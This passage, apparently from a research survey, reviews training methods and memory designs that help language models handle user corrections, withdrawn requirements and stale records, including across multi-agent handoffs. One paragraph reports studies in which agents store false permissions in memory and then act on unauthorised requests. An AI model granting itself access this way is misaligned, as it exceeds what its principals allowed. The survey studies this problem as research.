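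$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathrm{JS}\left(p_t^{\text{student}}, p_t^{\text{teacher}}\right)$$

$\mathrm{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. This method gives a training signal at every token, whereas reinforcement learning gives one score for a whole answer. This stage does not directly correct the student's earlier replies, which serve only as context for the answer it is learning to give.

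Both stages raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on split maths problems, from 44.7 per cent before training to 55.6 after the first stage and 71.7 after the second. Its single-turn score on the list was 71.5. When the researchers took the intermediate replies from a fixed set instead of the student's own output, the score after the second stage was only 60.0. Across five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the full method reached 92 to 100 per cent of the original single-turn score.

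Training reduced the share of conversations that ended without an attempted answer, even though the user had supplied everything, from 5 to 22 per cent to 1 to 3 per cent, so the trained models didn't improve by waiting forever. Telling the models to wait through a rule in the system prompt was much less reliable and made three of the five worse. The main drawback of the training was that the smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, dropped from 60.2 to 52.6 on the single-message list.

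However, the users in these tests add information and never retract it. Chen, Wu and Leskovec did run a small check in which the user first gives a false value and later corrects it. On 20 problems with ten conversations each, the trained Llama-3.1-8B scored 69.5 per cent, compared with 71.0 when the user made no mistakes. This is encouraging, but they report no score for the untrained model, so it's unclear how much the training helped. A model that waits may also never use the false value, and so have no wrong answer to undo.

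### Removing the model's earlier replies from the teacher's input

*MAIGO* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) supervises the replies in the middle of the conversation as well as the final one. At each middle turn, the teacher receives everything the user has said but none of the assistant's earlier replies, while the student receives both. If an earlier guess makes the student more likely to repeat it, training on the teacher's probabilities should reduce that tendency. At the last turn, the teacher also receives the complete request.

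They first checked that the earlier replies do harm. They took conversations that an untrained model had already had, deleted its replies, and let it write the final answer again:

| Task | Replies kept (%) | Replies deleted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 16.8 | 54.5 |
| Database queries | 38.2 | 43.2 |
| Maths | 60.2 | 78.0 |
| Python functions | 74.4 | 79.9 |

These gains are much larger than the average of 0.027 that *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* found when it replaced earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". The models and edits differ, but the harm caused by a model's own replies clearly varies by task.

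Training with MAIGO raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on split requests from 52.8 to 66.1 per cent. RLSTA reached 57.6 and GRPO 55.2, although Zheng and colleagues ran these competing methods themselves, with the same limit of 100 training steps. Without supervision of the middle turns, MAIGO reached 61.6. Single-turn performance fell only slightly, from 79.3 to 78.6, partly because a fifth of the training steps used complete requests.

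On tool calls, deleting the model's earlier replies from the untrained model's input worked better than training it (54.5 per cent against 46.8). The scoring procedures weren't identical, but a developer whose users never refer back to earlier replies might not need to train anything. MAIGO's advantage is that the model can still use its earlier replies when the user refers to them. Its main experiments contain no user corrections, so they don't show whether it would help a model act on them.

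### Basing the teacher's task on the user's decision

A complete request can be the wrong target if it includes something the user has dropped. Intent-OPSD, the training method that Chen, Chen and colleagues developed alongside Intent-Eval, avoids this by choosing the teacher's task according to the user's decision. In the onion example, the user has ordered four bags and proposes two. The teacher receives a single message, which contains "two bags" if the user accepts the change and "four bags" if the user rejects it or only asks neutral questions. The student always receives the full conversation.

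The loss is the same as in *Found in Conversation*, but here the student writes the final answer and the teacher evaluates it. Suppose the student's answer has reached "The chef bought". After an accepted change, the teacher might give "2" a probability of 0.98, while the student is still split between "2" and "4". Training moves the student towards the teacher at that exact point. (The probabilities are invented.)

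The researchers use a task only if the original model can solve both versions of it in one message, which leaves between 201 and 455 tasks of each type, depending on the model. They average the loss equally over the four kinds of conversation. For comparison, they also trained the models by supervised learning on the teacher's correct answers to the same tasks. These are the average scores of four models on maths, code, database queries and tool calls, in per cent:

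| Conversation | Untrained | Supervised training | Intent-OPSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.10 | 55.57 | 59.42 |
| Neutral questions | 42.71 | 51.83 | 55.55 |
| Accepted change | 40.96 | 43.03 | 50.93 |
| Rejected change | 31.46 | 39.13 | 38.57 |
| Mean | 40.31 | 47.39 | 51.12 |

Training raised the overall score by a substantial 10.81 points, but scores improved most in conversations where nothing changes. Before training, the models scored 14.6 points lower when a proposal was rejected than in the original conversation. After training, they scored 20.9 points lower, though the relative loss was about the same, at roughly a third of the original score. The training mostly made the models better at conversations in general, and did little to close the gap between discussing a change and making it.

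Intent-OPSD scored 7.9 points higher than supervised training after an accepted change but 0.6 points lower after a rejected one. In the longer test with four rejected proposals, supervised training scored 38.6 per cent and Intent-OPSD 35.2, both well above the untrained models' 26.8.

The averages also hide some failures, as scores after a rejected proposal fell in 4 of the 16 combinations of model and task. For example, Qwen3-8B's maths score after a rejection fell from 37.86 to 23.30 per cent (from 39 correct answers to 24 out of 103), while its score after an accepted proposal rose from 56 correct answers to 66. This would be expected if training had made the model more likely to use the latest number regardless of the decision. The researchers could check by counting how many of the new errors use the rejected value, as they did for untrained models. Anyone who trains a model this way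 therefore needs to test rejections separately.

### Penalising a return to withdrawn rules

None of the methods so far directly penalises the model for using something the user has withdrawn. Varshney and Yadav added such a penalty after simpler training had failed. With the simpler training, their Llama-3.1-8B learned to list the rules in force and the rules the user had withdrawn, but still followed many of the withdrawn ones. That training used only answers that passed every check, so it gave the model no signal to avoid bad answers.

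Training Llama on single messages with rules to follow raised the share of active rules it followed from 79.9 to 84.7 per cent, but also raised the share of withdrawn rules it still followed from 13.0 to 16.4 per cent. A model that gets better at following instructions may also follow withdrawn ones more often.

The full method, StateWise, therefore ends with training on pairs of answers to the same conversation. In most pairs, the rejected answer follows a withdrawn rule and the preferred answer passes every check. The model generates both answers, and a program labels them. Direct preference optimisation then raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. This training used 931 pairs and took 17 minutes on two data-centre graphics processors.

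In conversations with kinds of rules that were absent from the training data, the model followed 24.6 per cent of withdrawn rules before this stage and 9.4 per cent after it. The share of active rules it followed dropped only slightly, from 85.3 to 83.4 per cent. The contrast with the old rule seems to be essential, because pairs that only compared good and bad handling of *active* rules made the model follow more of the withdrawn rules, and pairs with shuffled labels had no effect.

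Preference training worked better here than in the RLSTA experiments, where it lowered accuracy after corrections. The tasks and the examples both differ. Varshney and Yadav's rejected answers mostly share one specific fault, whereas a maths answer could be wrong for many reasons.

The training lowers scores on benchmarks of single-turn instructions and on benchmarks where rules accumulate but are never withdrawn. Blending the trained weights with the original ones reverses this drop, but it also removes the improvement on withdrawn rules.

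Varshney and Yadav also tested an untrained model with a perfect list of rules in its input. When the list contained only the active rules, the model followed 14.8 per cent of the withdrawn ones. When it also named the withdrawn rules under a heading that said not to follow them, the figure rose to 38.0 per cent. A developer who keeps a record of withdrawn requirements should probably leave them out of an untrained model's input.

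### Training a model to keep the list of requirements

StateForge, which maintains a list of active requirements at run time, needs extra model calls in every turn. Zhang and colleagues tried two ways to reduce this overhead.

The first trains a small tracker and leaves the main model unchanged. The tracker writes its own lists, and training moves its output towards a teacher's. Training raised the score of a 2-billion-parameter tracker from 0.266 to 0.445. Zhang and colleagues compare this with 0.428 for a 122-billion-parameter tracker, but the comparison is doubtful because an appendix says that the training scores use a different evaluation protocol. In the experiment that produced 0.428, the untrained 2-billion-parameter tracker scored 0.156 rather than 0.266. The improvement from training seems real, but it isn't clear that the small tracker has caught up with the large one.

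The second method removes the tracker. A 35-billion-parameter model learns from a teacher's examples that explicitly update the requirements in their reasoning before answering. Its score on changing dialogues rose from 0.296 to 0.461, while its score on complete requests fell from 0.745 to 0.718. The gap shrank from 0.449 to 0.257, with a small part of that change due to the lower score on complete requests.

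Varshney and Yadav's model, by contrast, learned to write the list but not to follow it. The StateForge agent differs in that it learns from examples of whole tasks, with the updates inside the reasoning, and is more than four times as large. Neither experiment isolates the reason for the different results.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Training data | Training signal | Were corrections part of the test? | Parameters | Side effects or risks |
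|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLSTA | 500–600 filtered maths conversations, 100–200 of them with corrections | Correct final answer, plus fit to the complete request | Yes, in maths | 3–7 billion | Single-turn maths almost unchanged |
| Abstention rewards | Split problems, some with pieces missing | Correct answer, or "Abstain" if the problem is incomplete | No | 7 billion | May reward unhelpful refusals |
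| Found in Conversation | Split maths problems with example questions and deferrals | Own token probabilities on the complete list | Only in a check on 20 problems | 3–14 billion | Smallest model lost 7.6 points on the list |
| MAIGO | About 6,400 split tasks of each type | Own token probabilities without earlier replies | Not in the main experiments | 3–8 billion | Qwen2.5-7B lost 0.7 points on complete requests |
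| Intent-OPSD | 201–455 tasks of each type, in four versions | Own token probabilities on the task the user settled on | Yes, accepted and rejected changes | 7–26 billion | Worse after rejections in 4 of 16 combinations |
| StateWise | Scripted conversations with changing format rules | Preference for answers that drop withdrawn rules | Yes, amended and withdrawn rules | 7–8 billion | Lower scores on some other instruction tests |
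| StateForge agent | Tasks with replaced and withdrawn requirements | A teacher's reasoning with explicit updates | Yes | 35 billion | Score on complete requests fell from 0.745 to 0.718 |

We can't rank these methods by their final scores. Four of the papers test an untrained Qwen2.5-7B on split problems from GSM8K, and it scores 49.5 per cent in Intent-OPSD, 58.9 in *Found in Conversation*, 63.8 in RLSTA and 70.5 in MAIGO. These differences come from the choice of problems, the simulated user and the scoring, and they are as large as many of the gains from training.

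For explicit corrections with a checkable answer, the RLSTA experiments most directly support reinforcement learning on corrected conversations, with or without the anchor. If users often suggest ideas and then drop them, StateWise's pairs address the problem more directly, though so far they cover only formatting rules. *Found in Conversation* and MAIGO are better choices when users mainly supply missing details.

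### Training for requests like the memo

No program can mark a memo as correct, which rules out a simple correctness reward, but self-distillation doesn't need one. The teacher could receive the notes and a request for an engineering postmortem, while the student receives the whole conversation, including the board-style draft. If the student then began with strategy, the teacher would presumably assign that opening a low probability, and training would make the student less likely to produce it.

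The RLSTA experiments partly support this. In maths, training with the anchor alone, without a reward for correct answers, did about as well as the full method. However, the filter had still used correct answers to choose the conversations. When the filter was also removed, the anchor only matched ordinary GRPO on the same unfiltered data. The teacher also limits what the student can learn. If the model writes vague postmortems even when the request is clear, the training will teach it to do the same after a correction.

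Finding the right complete request is harder. Benchmarks include it, but for logs of real conversations, someone has to work out which requirements were still active at the end. A mistake there would train the model to ignore a valid correction. Chen, Chen and colleagues suggest extracting the requirements automatically, checking them for consistency and sending ambiguous cases to a person.

The training data could also make a model too compliant, because the user's latest decision in these conversations is always right. Developers could add conversations in which the user is wrong about a fact. The teacher would then receive only the original question, because the false claim doesn't change what the user wants to know. This extension is untested. Developers who try it should separately measure how the model handles valid revisions, invalid revisions, rejected proposals, and ordinary single-turn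 requests, both before and after training.

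## Correcting memories and summaries

The repairs and training methods described so far work within one conversation. Many assistants also have a memory, where the system writes short records about the user during or after a conversation and searches them in later ones. Once a wrong guess is in those records, starting a new conversation no longer gets rid of it.

### From one memo to the next

Suppose the memo assistant has such a memory. While it drafts the board version, the system saves the record "This user's reviews are board meetings", which the user never said. The user then explains that the memo is for an engineering postmortem. The system may save nothing from that message, or it may add "The rollout memo was for a postmortem" and leave the earlier record unchanged. A month later, the user starts a new conversation and asks for help with notes for "Thursday's review". The system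 retrieves the record about reviews because it resembles the request, and adds it to the model's input. The assistant writes for executives again, and the user can't see why because the record doesn't appear in the conversation.

The process can break down in four places:

- The system doesn't store the correction.
- It stores the correction but leaves the old record active.
- It retrieves the old record instead of the new one.
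- It retrieves the new record, but the model doesn't apply it.

The user gets the same bad memo each time, so a developer can't tell from the memo alone what to fix. In this example, the system had also made an earlier mistake by saving a guess as a fact. Summaries can introduce the same mistake within a single conversation.

### Summaries that settle open questions

Lin and colleagues found that only 37.5 per cent of the summaries of their ambiguous requests kept the ambiguity open. The rest presented an open question as settled. These percentages would fit a sample of as few as 40 summaries, so the true rate is uncertain. Only 5.0 per cent of all the summaries contained the reading that the user later rejected, so most of those that dropped the ambiguity did not record it.

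A summary that presents an interpretation as settled is still risky because it leaves out the reason to doubt it. If the summary replaces the original request with "memo for a board review", the assistant treats that reading as almost certain from the start, and a single correction may not be enough to change it.

Lin and colleagues also compared the full conversation history with two shorter substitutes:

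| What the model received | Success (%) | Stated constraints met (%) | Residue score | Revised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 43.2 | 72.5 | 0.177 | 90.7 |
| Summary | 48.7 | 75.2 | 0.228 | 89.4 |
| Ledger with one current state | 44.6 | 71.9 | 0.295 | 85.8 |

The summary led to better answers but also more residue, perhaps because it removes both clutter and the signs that a guess was only a guess. Lin and colleagues don't test this explanation directly. The ledger, which also left extra residue, produced the fewest revisions, perhaps because a form with a single entry for "audience" has no way to record "not sure yet".

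Compaction, the automatic summarising of a long history, doesn't seem to help much when users explicitly change their requests. Zhang and colleagues replayed the same 125 medium-difficulty dialogues to Qwen3.5-122B with and without it. The model averaged 0.367 with the full history, 0.354 with the rolling summary from the tool Deep Agents, and 0.392 with the two-phase compaction from the tool OpenHarness. It got full marks on 33, 32 and 37 tasks, and differences that small could easily be chance. StateForge scored 0.467.

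Zhang and colleagues point out that a shorter history can still contain both the old value and its replacement, so the model has to infer which one applies. It can also contain decisions that followed from the old value, such as the batch file in the earlier backup script example.

### How a guess becomes a fact about the user

Long-term memory loses the same kind of information. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) built 350 pairs of customer-service conversations. In one version of each pair, the user states something directly, such as their home city. In the other, the same claim comes from the assistant, a tool or a third party, and the user never confirms it. In one group of pairs, which closely matches the memo, the assistant suggests a standing choice and the user neither accepts nor repeats it.

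Seven models then wrote memories of these conversations under seven sets of instructions, five of them adapted from existing memory products. In 48 of the 49 combinations, the memories stated some unconfirmed claims as facts about the user. In the other combination, the memories included none of them.

On average, the systems left out 74.0 per cent of the unconfirmed claims, kept 8.2 per cent with some sign of where they came from, and stored 17.8 per cent as facts. When a system did keep an unconfirmed claim, it lost the source about two times in three. GPT-5.5 stored only 5.2 per cent as facts, mostly because it stored so little overall. When the instructions required it to store the claim, that figure rose to 44.9 per cent.

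When the instructions required storage, the seven models recorded an average of 55.8 per cent of the unconfirmed claims as facts. Also telling the models to preserve who had said what and whether the user had agreed reduced this to 9.9 per cent, and they still stored almost as many claims.

The wording of a record matters as well as its source. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave five models a false memory about Alice, who may only view files. When the memory read "Alice's clearance is admin", every model granted 81 per cent of her requests. When it read "probably an admin", they granted between zero and 40 per cent. Attributing the flat claim to a user made a large difference to only one model. Two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, turned a casual remark about Alice's promotion into a flat statement in all ten trials, while a store that kept the original sentences never did.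 The scenarios are few and artificial, and the 81 per cent partly reflects the mix of requests, so the comparison between wordings is more informative than the rates themselves.

Agents can also give themselves permissions in this way. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, tested seven models as memory writers in procurement, cybersecurity and finance. Misreadings and failed updates left false permission in the models' records for up to 45.4 per cent of unauthorised requests. Agents that read a false permission in memory acted on it in 99.0 per cent of trials.

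### Corrections that never reach the store

Memory products can handle a correction well if they receive it. In another of Kwon's tests, Alice really had been an administrator and then lost that status. When the change was mentioned in the same session, mem0 and LangMem both updated the record, and the agent wrongly granted none of 16 requests. When it happened in a session the memory system never received, the agent wrongly granted 11 of 16 with mem0 and 12 of 16 with LangMem.

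A system can also receive a correction and not save it. Zhan and colleagues found that their systems stored only 61.5 per cent of the facts that users stated directly. Those facts came up in passing, so a system might be more likely to save a clear correction such as "no, I meant the postmortem", but developers can't assume that it will.

Later rewriting can remove a correction too. *Supersede* (Patel, 2026) used 78 questions about facts that had changed during real conversations. GPT-5.4 answered 92 per cent correctly with the conversations in its input, but 77 per cent with only its own notes, which it rewrote after each session and which could hold 300 characters. With longer histories of about 48 sessions, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini got 7 of 25 questions right whether its notes could hold 300 characters or about 7,150.

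These results may reflect forgetting more than a failure to update. When asked where Rachel had moved, GPT-5.4 replied that it had no information about her, rather than giving an outdated location. Patel doesn't include questions about facts that stayed the same, where some of the 15-point gap would probably also appear. Training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to keep current values raised its score from 7 to 13 correct answers out of 78 in a single run. By OpenAI's own figures, which Patel also cites, the company's memory system updates outdated context correctly 75.1 per cent of the time, up from 9.4 per cent in 2024.

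### Old records that stay active

A new fact often makes an old record wrong without mentioning it. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, built 400 scenarios of this kind. In one, a user who cycles to work every day later mentions a broken leg. The system then has to answer three kinds of question:

- a direct one, such as whether the user still commutes by bike
- one that assumes the old situation, such as a request for a maintenance plan because the user rides every day
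- an open one, such as a request for this week's commute plan

In half of the scenarios, the old and new remarks concern the same thing, as when someone who lives in Seattle sets up the utilities for a new flat in Portland. In the other half, the change has a knock-on effect, as with the broken leg. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| System | Direct: same thing | Direct: knock-on | Assumed: same thing | Assumed: knock-on | Open: same thing | Open: knock-on | Overall |
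|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0 | 69.0 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 71.0 | 55.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0 | 42.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 39.0 | 23.0 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 29.0 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 1.5 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 52.5 | 21.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 23.5 | 7.5 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 91.0 | 89.0 | 78.0 | 75.0 | 32.0 | 43.0 | 68.0 |

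Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model without a separate memory system, usually identified outdated facts when asked directly, but it accepted the old fact most of the time when the user's question assumed it. Of the five existing memory systems tested, only LightMem scored higher than GPT-4o-mini with no memory system. Mem0 scored 8.3 and Zep 6.0.

Some of the scenarios are debatable. In one, a user who has got used to life in Portland finds a bark scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat, and the system is supposed to conclude that the user no longer lives there. But the user could be on holiday, and a sensible assistant might ask. The memo user's correction is explicit, so it should be easier to handle than anything in this benchmark.

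LightMem's logs show that it found the matching old record in 60.5 per cent of cases when a new remark arrived. It marked only 3.3 per cent of those old records for an update, so nearly all of them stayed in the store beside the new information.

CUPMem, a prototype that Chao and colleagues built in response, does this work as soon as new information arrives. It searches for old records on the same subject and on subjects the change might affect. A model then keeps each record, marks it stale, replaces it, or treats the current value as unknown. The assistant answers using only the records that pass this check. CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7 to 68.0, mainly because the system stopped accepting outdated assumptions. But on open requests it scored only 32 and 43 per cent, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro without a memory system.

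### Retrieving a record and using it

Many memory systems retrieve records by their similarity to the user's message, which favours old records. A question about cycling to work is much more similar to the old record "cycles to work" than to the new record "broke a leg". LightMem ranked an old record first for 88.2 per cent of direct questions and a new one first for 5.2 per cent. For open requests that didn't mention the old situation, the figures were 25.5 and 20.2 per cent.

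Even so, the new information was in the top 20 results for 77.5 per cent of the direct questions and 67.8 per cent of the open ones. When it was there, the assistant still failed 56.1 per cent of the direct questions and 78.6 per cent of the open ones. These failures show that retrieving the correction isn't enough, though they don't all show that the model ignored a correct record, because old records were often in the results too.

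One remedy is to check the draft before the user sees it, by listing what it assumes about the user and comparing the list with memory. This check can miss unstated assumptions. A weekly commute plan, for example, can depend on cycling without stating that the user can cycle. In *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (Sun and He, 2026), GPT-5.5 found the outdated assumption this way in 88 per cent of answers to direct questions, all answers to questions that assumed the old situation, and 38 per cent of answers to open requests.

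Their system therefore also works in the other direction, starting from facts about the user that have changed and checking whether the draft fits each current value. On the STALE scenarios, with Claude Sonnet 5 writing the drafts, an early version that checked in both directions raised the score from 0.395 to 0.686. In the final version, a model also has to state the old and new values for each change, with a dated quotation for both. This raised the score to 0.736, a gain of 5.0 points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 7.2). A control with the same evidence and the same number of model calls reached only 0.692, so the extra computation doesn't explain the improvement. The score doesn't show that this approach beats CUPMem, because CUPMem used a much weaker model.

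The check takes six model calls and adds about five seconds to a reply. The full version also rewrote 80 per cent of the answers in conversations where nothing had changed, mostly to add questions that the user didn't need. A version that made only definite repairs rewrote 3 per cent of them and still scored 0.723, so it seems the better choice for most products. The system brought no significant improvement on a harder set of 120 scenarios.

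### A test for each fault

Shi, Tang and Tung (2026), in *A-TMA*, argue for testing the store, the search and the final answer separately, because a single accuracy score can hide where a memory system failed. For the memo, a developer could make the correction in one session, send the request about "Thursday's review" in another, and run these tests in order:

| Fault | Test | Sign of the fault |
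|---|---|---|
| Correction not stored | Read the store after the first session, without going through the model | No record mentions the postmortem |
| Old record not invalidated | Look up the board-meeting record and anything the system inferred from it | Any of them is still active |
| Wrong record retrieved | Log which records enter the model's input in the second session | The board record is there, or the postmortem record is missing |
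| Right record not applied | Put only the correct record into the input by hand and repeat the request | The notes still open with strategy |

The last test needs a baseline, because some postmortem notes would open with strategy anyway. For the baseline, the developer can send the same request with a store that has the correct record and never contained the guess. If the notes are fine with only the correct record but open with strategy when both records are present, the old record is causing the problem, and the developer should fix invalidation or retrieval before changing the model.

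The second session should include all three kinds of question from STALE, since a system that passes the direct question may fail the others. The developer should also give the system a fact that never changes. If the system loses that fact too, the problem is forgetting.

### A record that can be corrected

For a correction to work later, the system has to keep some information that a plain sentence like "This user's reviews are board meetings" leaves out. Each record needs at least four fields besides its text:

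- *Source*: who made the claim, with the original words or a link to them
- *Status*: confirmed, tentative, unresolved or withdrawn
- *Date*: when the source made the claim
- *Dependencies*: the other records it relies on

In this format, the memo assistant's store might look like this before and after the correction:

| Record | Source | Date | Depends on | Status before | Status after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
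| R1: The review on 4 March is a board meeting | Assistant's guess from "tomorrow's review" | 3 March | – | Tentative | Withdrawn |
| R2: The memo should open with strategy | Assistant's inference | 3 March | R1 | Tentative | Withdrawn |
| R3: The outage began at 14:10 | User's notes | 3 March | – | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| R4: The review on 4 March is an engineering postmortem | User's correction | 3 March | – | – | Confirmed |

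The update takes four steps:

1. The system saves the correction as R4, with the user's own words as its source.
2. It looks for active records that conflict with R4, finds R1 and withdraws it.
3. It looks for records that depend on R1 and finds R2. Nothing else supports R2, so the system withdraws that too. If the user had separately asked for strategy first, R2 would keep that support and the system would mark it unresolved and ask.
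4. It gives the model R3 and R4 for the next draft, and leaves out R1 and R2.

A simpler system that searched for records contradicting the correction would probably miss R2, which mentions neither a board nor a postmortem. The next memo would then open with strategy for no apparent reason.

R4 also covers only one meeting. When the user asks about "Thursday's review" a month later, the store has no confirmed information about that review, so the assistant should ask what kind it is. Concluding from R4 that all of this user's reviews are postmortems would repeat the original mistake with a different guess.

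### How much of this design researchers have tested

Source labels have the strongest support. Zhan and colleagues gave seven models a stored claim and a task that depended on it. Without labels, the models acted on 50.3 per cent of the claims they should not have used and 49.4 per cent of those they should have, so they didn't distinguish between the two. Correct labels reduced the wrong actions to 5.8 per cent and slightly increased the right ones, to 53.9 per cent. In a complete pipeline where another model assigned the labels, wrong actions fell from 59 of 350 cases to none, and right actions rose from 139 to 140. Only one combination of models ran the whole pipeline, and labels can't restore a fact the system failed to store.

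Kwon's finding that an "unverified" tag worked badly probably doesn't contradict Zhan and colleagues' results. Kwon put the same tag on correct and incorrect memories, so it couldn't help a model distinguish them, whereas Zhan and colleagues' labels differed between records and came with rules about what each label allowed. A firmer instruction not to trust memory made Kwon's agents refuse to decide even when the memory was right. Adding a second, reliable source solved the problem in all three models that Kwon tested with one, so an agent should check anything high-stakes against such a source instead of relying on one record.

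If the user first said Seattle and later Portland, both records have the same source, so the system needs a status and a date to tell which is current. CUPMem's results support giving records a status. So do those of Shi and colleagues, whose system keeps old records and labels records as current, historical or a change from one to the other. Adding their system to Graphiti/Zep, an existing memory system, raised accuracy on conflicting facts by 24 percentage points, though the size of the benefit depended on the underlying memory system.

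Keeping withdrawn records in the store lets the assistant answer questions about the past, but for other requests they should stay out of the model's input. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, compared the options in four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The input contained an outdated memory and the current value, and the model had to choose an action:

| Model size (parameters) | Both values, unmarked | Both values, with source and date | Outdated value removed |
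|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.43 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 4 billion | 0.37 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 8 billion | 0.41 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

Adding the source and date helped every model, but removing the old value helped more. This fits Varshney and Yadav's finding that a model followed more of the withdrawn rules when its input listed them as withdrawn.

Hu and Ramachandran also tested scenarios in which the outdated memory was the only information available. The models followed it 92 to 100 per cent of the time, but they had little alternative because nothing in the input showed that it was out of date. Getting better answers in these cases requires correcting the stored memory.

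Wrong dates can make a model rely more on outdated information. When an outdated note carried a later date than the current information, the 8-billion-parameter model's reliance on it rose by 56 percentage points, compared with 26 in the smallest model. A difference of one day was enough to increase reliance. A memory system that rewrites its records in the background could easily cause this problem by giving an old guess the date of the rewrite, so the date field should hold the date of the original statement.

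Even a correct date doesn't show whether a newer statement replaces an older one. Sun and He tested their date-and-quotation check on 290 pairs in which the later statement didn't replace the earlier one, and all of them passed. A model or the user still has to judge what the new statement means.

Dependencies have the least evidence. StateForge deletes conclusions along with the requirements they came from, but only within one conversation, and Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how much that step contributes. CUPMem searches for affected records when new information arrives rather than following stored links. Stored links would identify R2 as affected, because the system could record its reliance on R1 when it wrote R2. But no system would record in advance that a commute depends on an unbroken leg, so links would miss the effect of the cyclist's injury, and a developer probably needs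 both links and search. Nobody has yet tested all four fields together, or on a guess about purpose or audience like the one in the memo.

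## Keeping a stale framing from spreading between agents

A memory system can carry an old framing into a later conversation. A team of agents (models that work through tasks in steps, often with tools) can spread one within a single job, because each agent has its own input and the user usually corrects only one of them. Agents pass tasks and results to each other in messages or files called *handoffs*. Every handoff between the agent that received the correction and the final answer has to preserve that correction.

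### One corrected request, four agents

Suppose the user sends the memo request to a planner, which works with two workers and a reviewer. The planner makes the same wrong guess as the single assistant and writes a brief for a board memo. The other three agents receive this brief. The first worker collects facts about the rollout, the second drafts the memo, and the reviewer checks the draft against the brief.

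While the agents are working, the user tells the planner that the memo is for an engineering postmortem. The planner acknowledges this and asks the first worker to look for root causes, but it doesn't tell the reviewer or the second worker, which has already started drafting a board memo. The second worker puts the root causes in the middle of that draft. The reviewer checks the draft against the board brief and approves the opening about strategy. It asks for the root causes, the only part that reflects the correction, to be removed because they are too technical for a board.

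The correction can get lost at six points:

| Point | What goes wrong | Sign in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| User to planner | The planner acknowledges the correction but keeps its plan | The plan still describes a board memo |
| Planner to workers | Only one worker gets the correction, or a paraphrase drops the purpose | The second worker's input never mentions a postmortem |
| Inside a worker | The worker has both briefs and follows the old one | Both briefs are in the input, but the draft opens with strategy |
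| Unfinished work | The worker accepts the new brief but keeps its half-written draft | The headings date from before the correction |
| Combining results | A worker merges parts made under different briefs | Root causes appear inside a board memo |
| Review | The reviewer uses the old brief | The review comments mention the board |

A correction can get lost between agents even when no model makes a mistake. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a bug report for PraisonAI, a tool for building agent teams. The software added the user's message to the history only after the model had processed the handoff, so the receiving agent never received the message.

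Nobody seems to have measured how often a team like this one keeps a user's correction. Most studies of agent teams are about wrong facts or plans that the models produced or the researchers planted. These studies can still show which handoffs are risky and whether early checks help, because a wrong number and a wrong audience both spread when the next agent builds on them. But their error rates probably don't apply to corrections, because a program can compare a number with its source, while an agent can check a memo's purpose only against what the user said.

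### A subagent that inherits an outdated conclusion

*The Delegation Danger Band* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. In its experiments, a parent agent starts a subagent and passes on some of its notes. One task is to find the largest category of spending. The records list $40 and $30 for groceries and $50, $25 and $40 for dining, so the answer is dining. An outdated note names groceries, which was correct before the later dining bills arrived. The subagent always has the full records, so it could find the answer without any notes.

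These are the percentages of correct answers on two kinds of task, adding up spending and counting. Where the outdated note is present, it appears 32 times:

| Qwen3 model (parameters) | Records only | With current note | With current and outdated notes | With outdated note only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 53 | 82 | 53 | 22 |
| 1.7 billion | 66 | 97 | 47 | 1 |
| 4 billion | 82 | 100 | 97 | 10 |
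| 8 billion | 85 | 100 | 98 | 6 |

The two larger models did well when they had both notes. With only the outdated note, the largest model chose the outdated answer 94 per cent of the time, even though the records in its input contradicted it. The larger models apparently did well by comparing the two notes rather than checking the records.

This makes the second worker in the memo example the bigger worry. It has only the board brief, with no other brief to compare it to. It may also have nothing like the spending records, since notes about a rollout don't show which meeting the memo is for.

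Thirty-two copies of one outdated note is unrealistic, and a single copy did much less harm. With the current note and one outdated note, the 1.7-billion-parameter model still scored 24 points higher than with the records alone. In a smaller test of the same model, 32 outdated notes lowered the score when they came last but not when they came first. If a planner copies the whole conversation into a handoff, the correction will usually come after the old brief, which should help, but attaching an old summary or draft at the end recreates the harmful order.

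In a more realistic version, the parent agent reached the outdated conclusion itself, corrected it, and passed on its own notes. With 32 copies of the outdated note, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 43 points lower than it did with the records alone. The two larger models showed no clear change.

Passing on only the current note gave the best average across the four models, at 94.8 per cent, compared with 73.7 when the subagent inherited both notes and 71.5 when it started with the records alone. However, the researchers chose the right note themselves, while a real planner would have to work out which note is current. The benefit was only 2 to 3 points for the two larger models, so for a capable model, leaving out the old note probably matters less than including the current one.

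### Redirecting an agent in the middle of a task

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests changes to a request, though with one agent instead of a team. Its benchmark, InterruptBench, has 165 tasks on websites such as a shop, a forum and a map. The agent starts on an initial request. After it has taken 60 per cent of its usual number of actions, a message from the user adds, corrects or withdraws a detail. As in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, the final request is always the original benchmark task.

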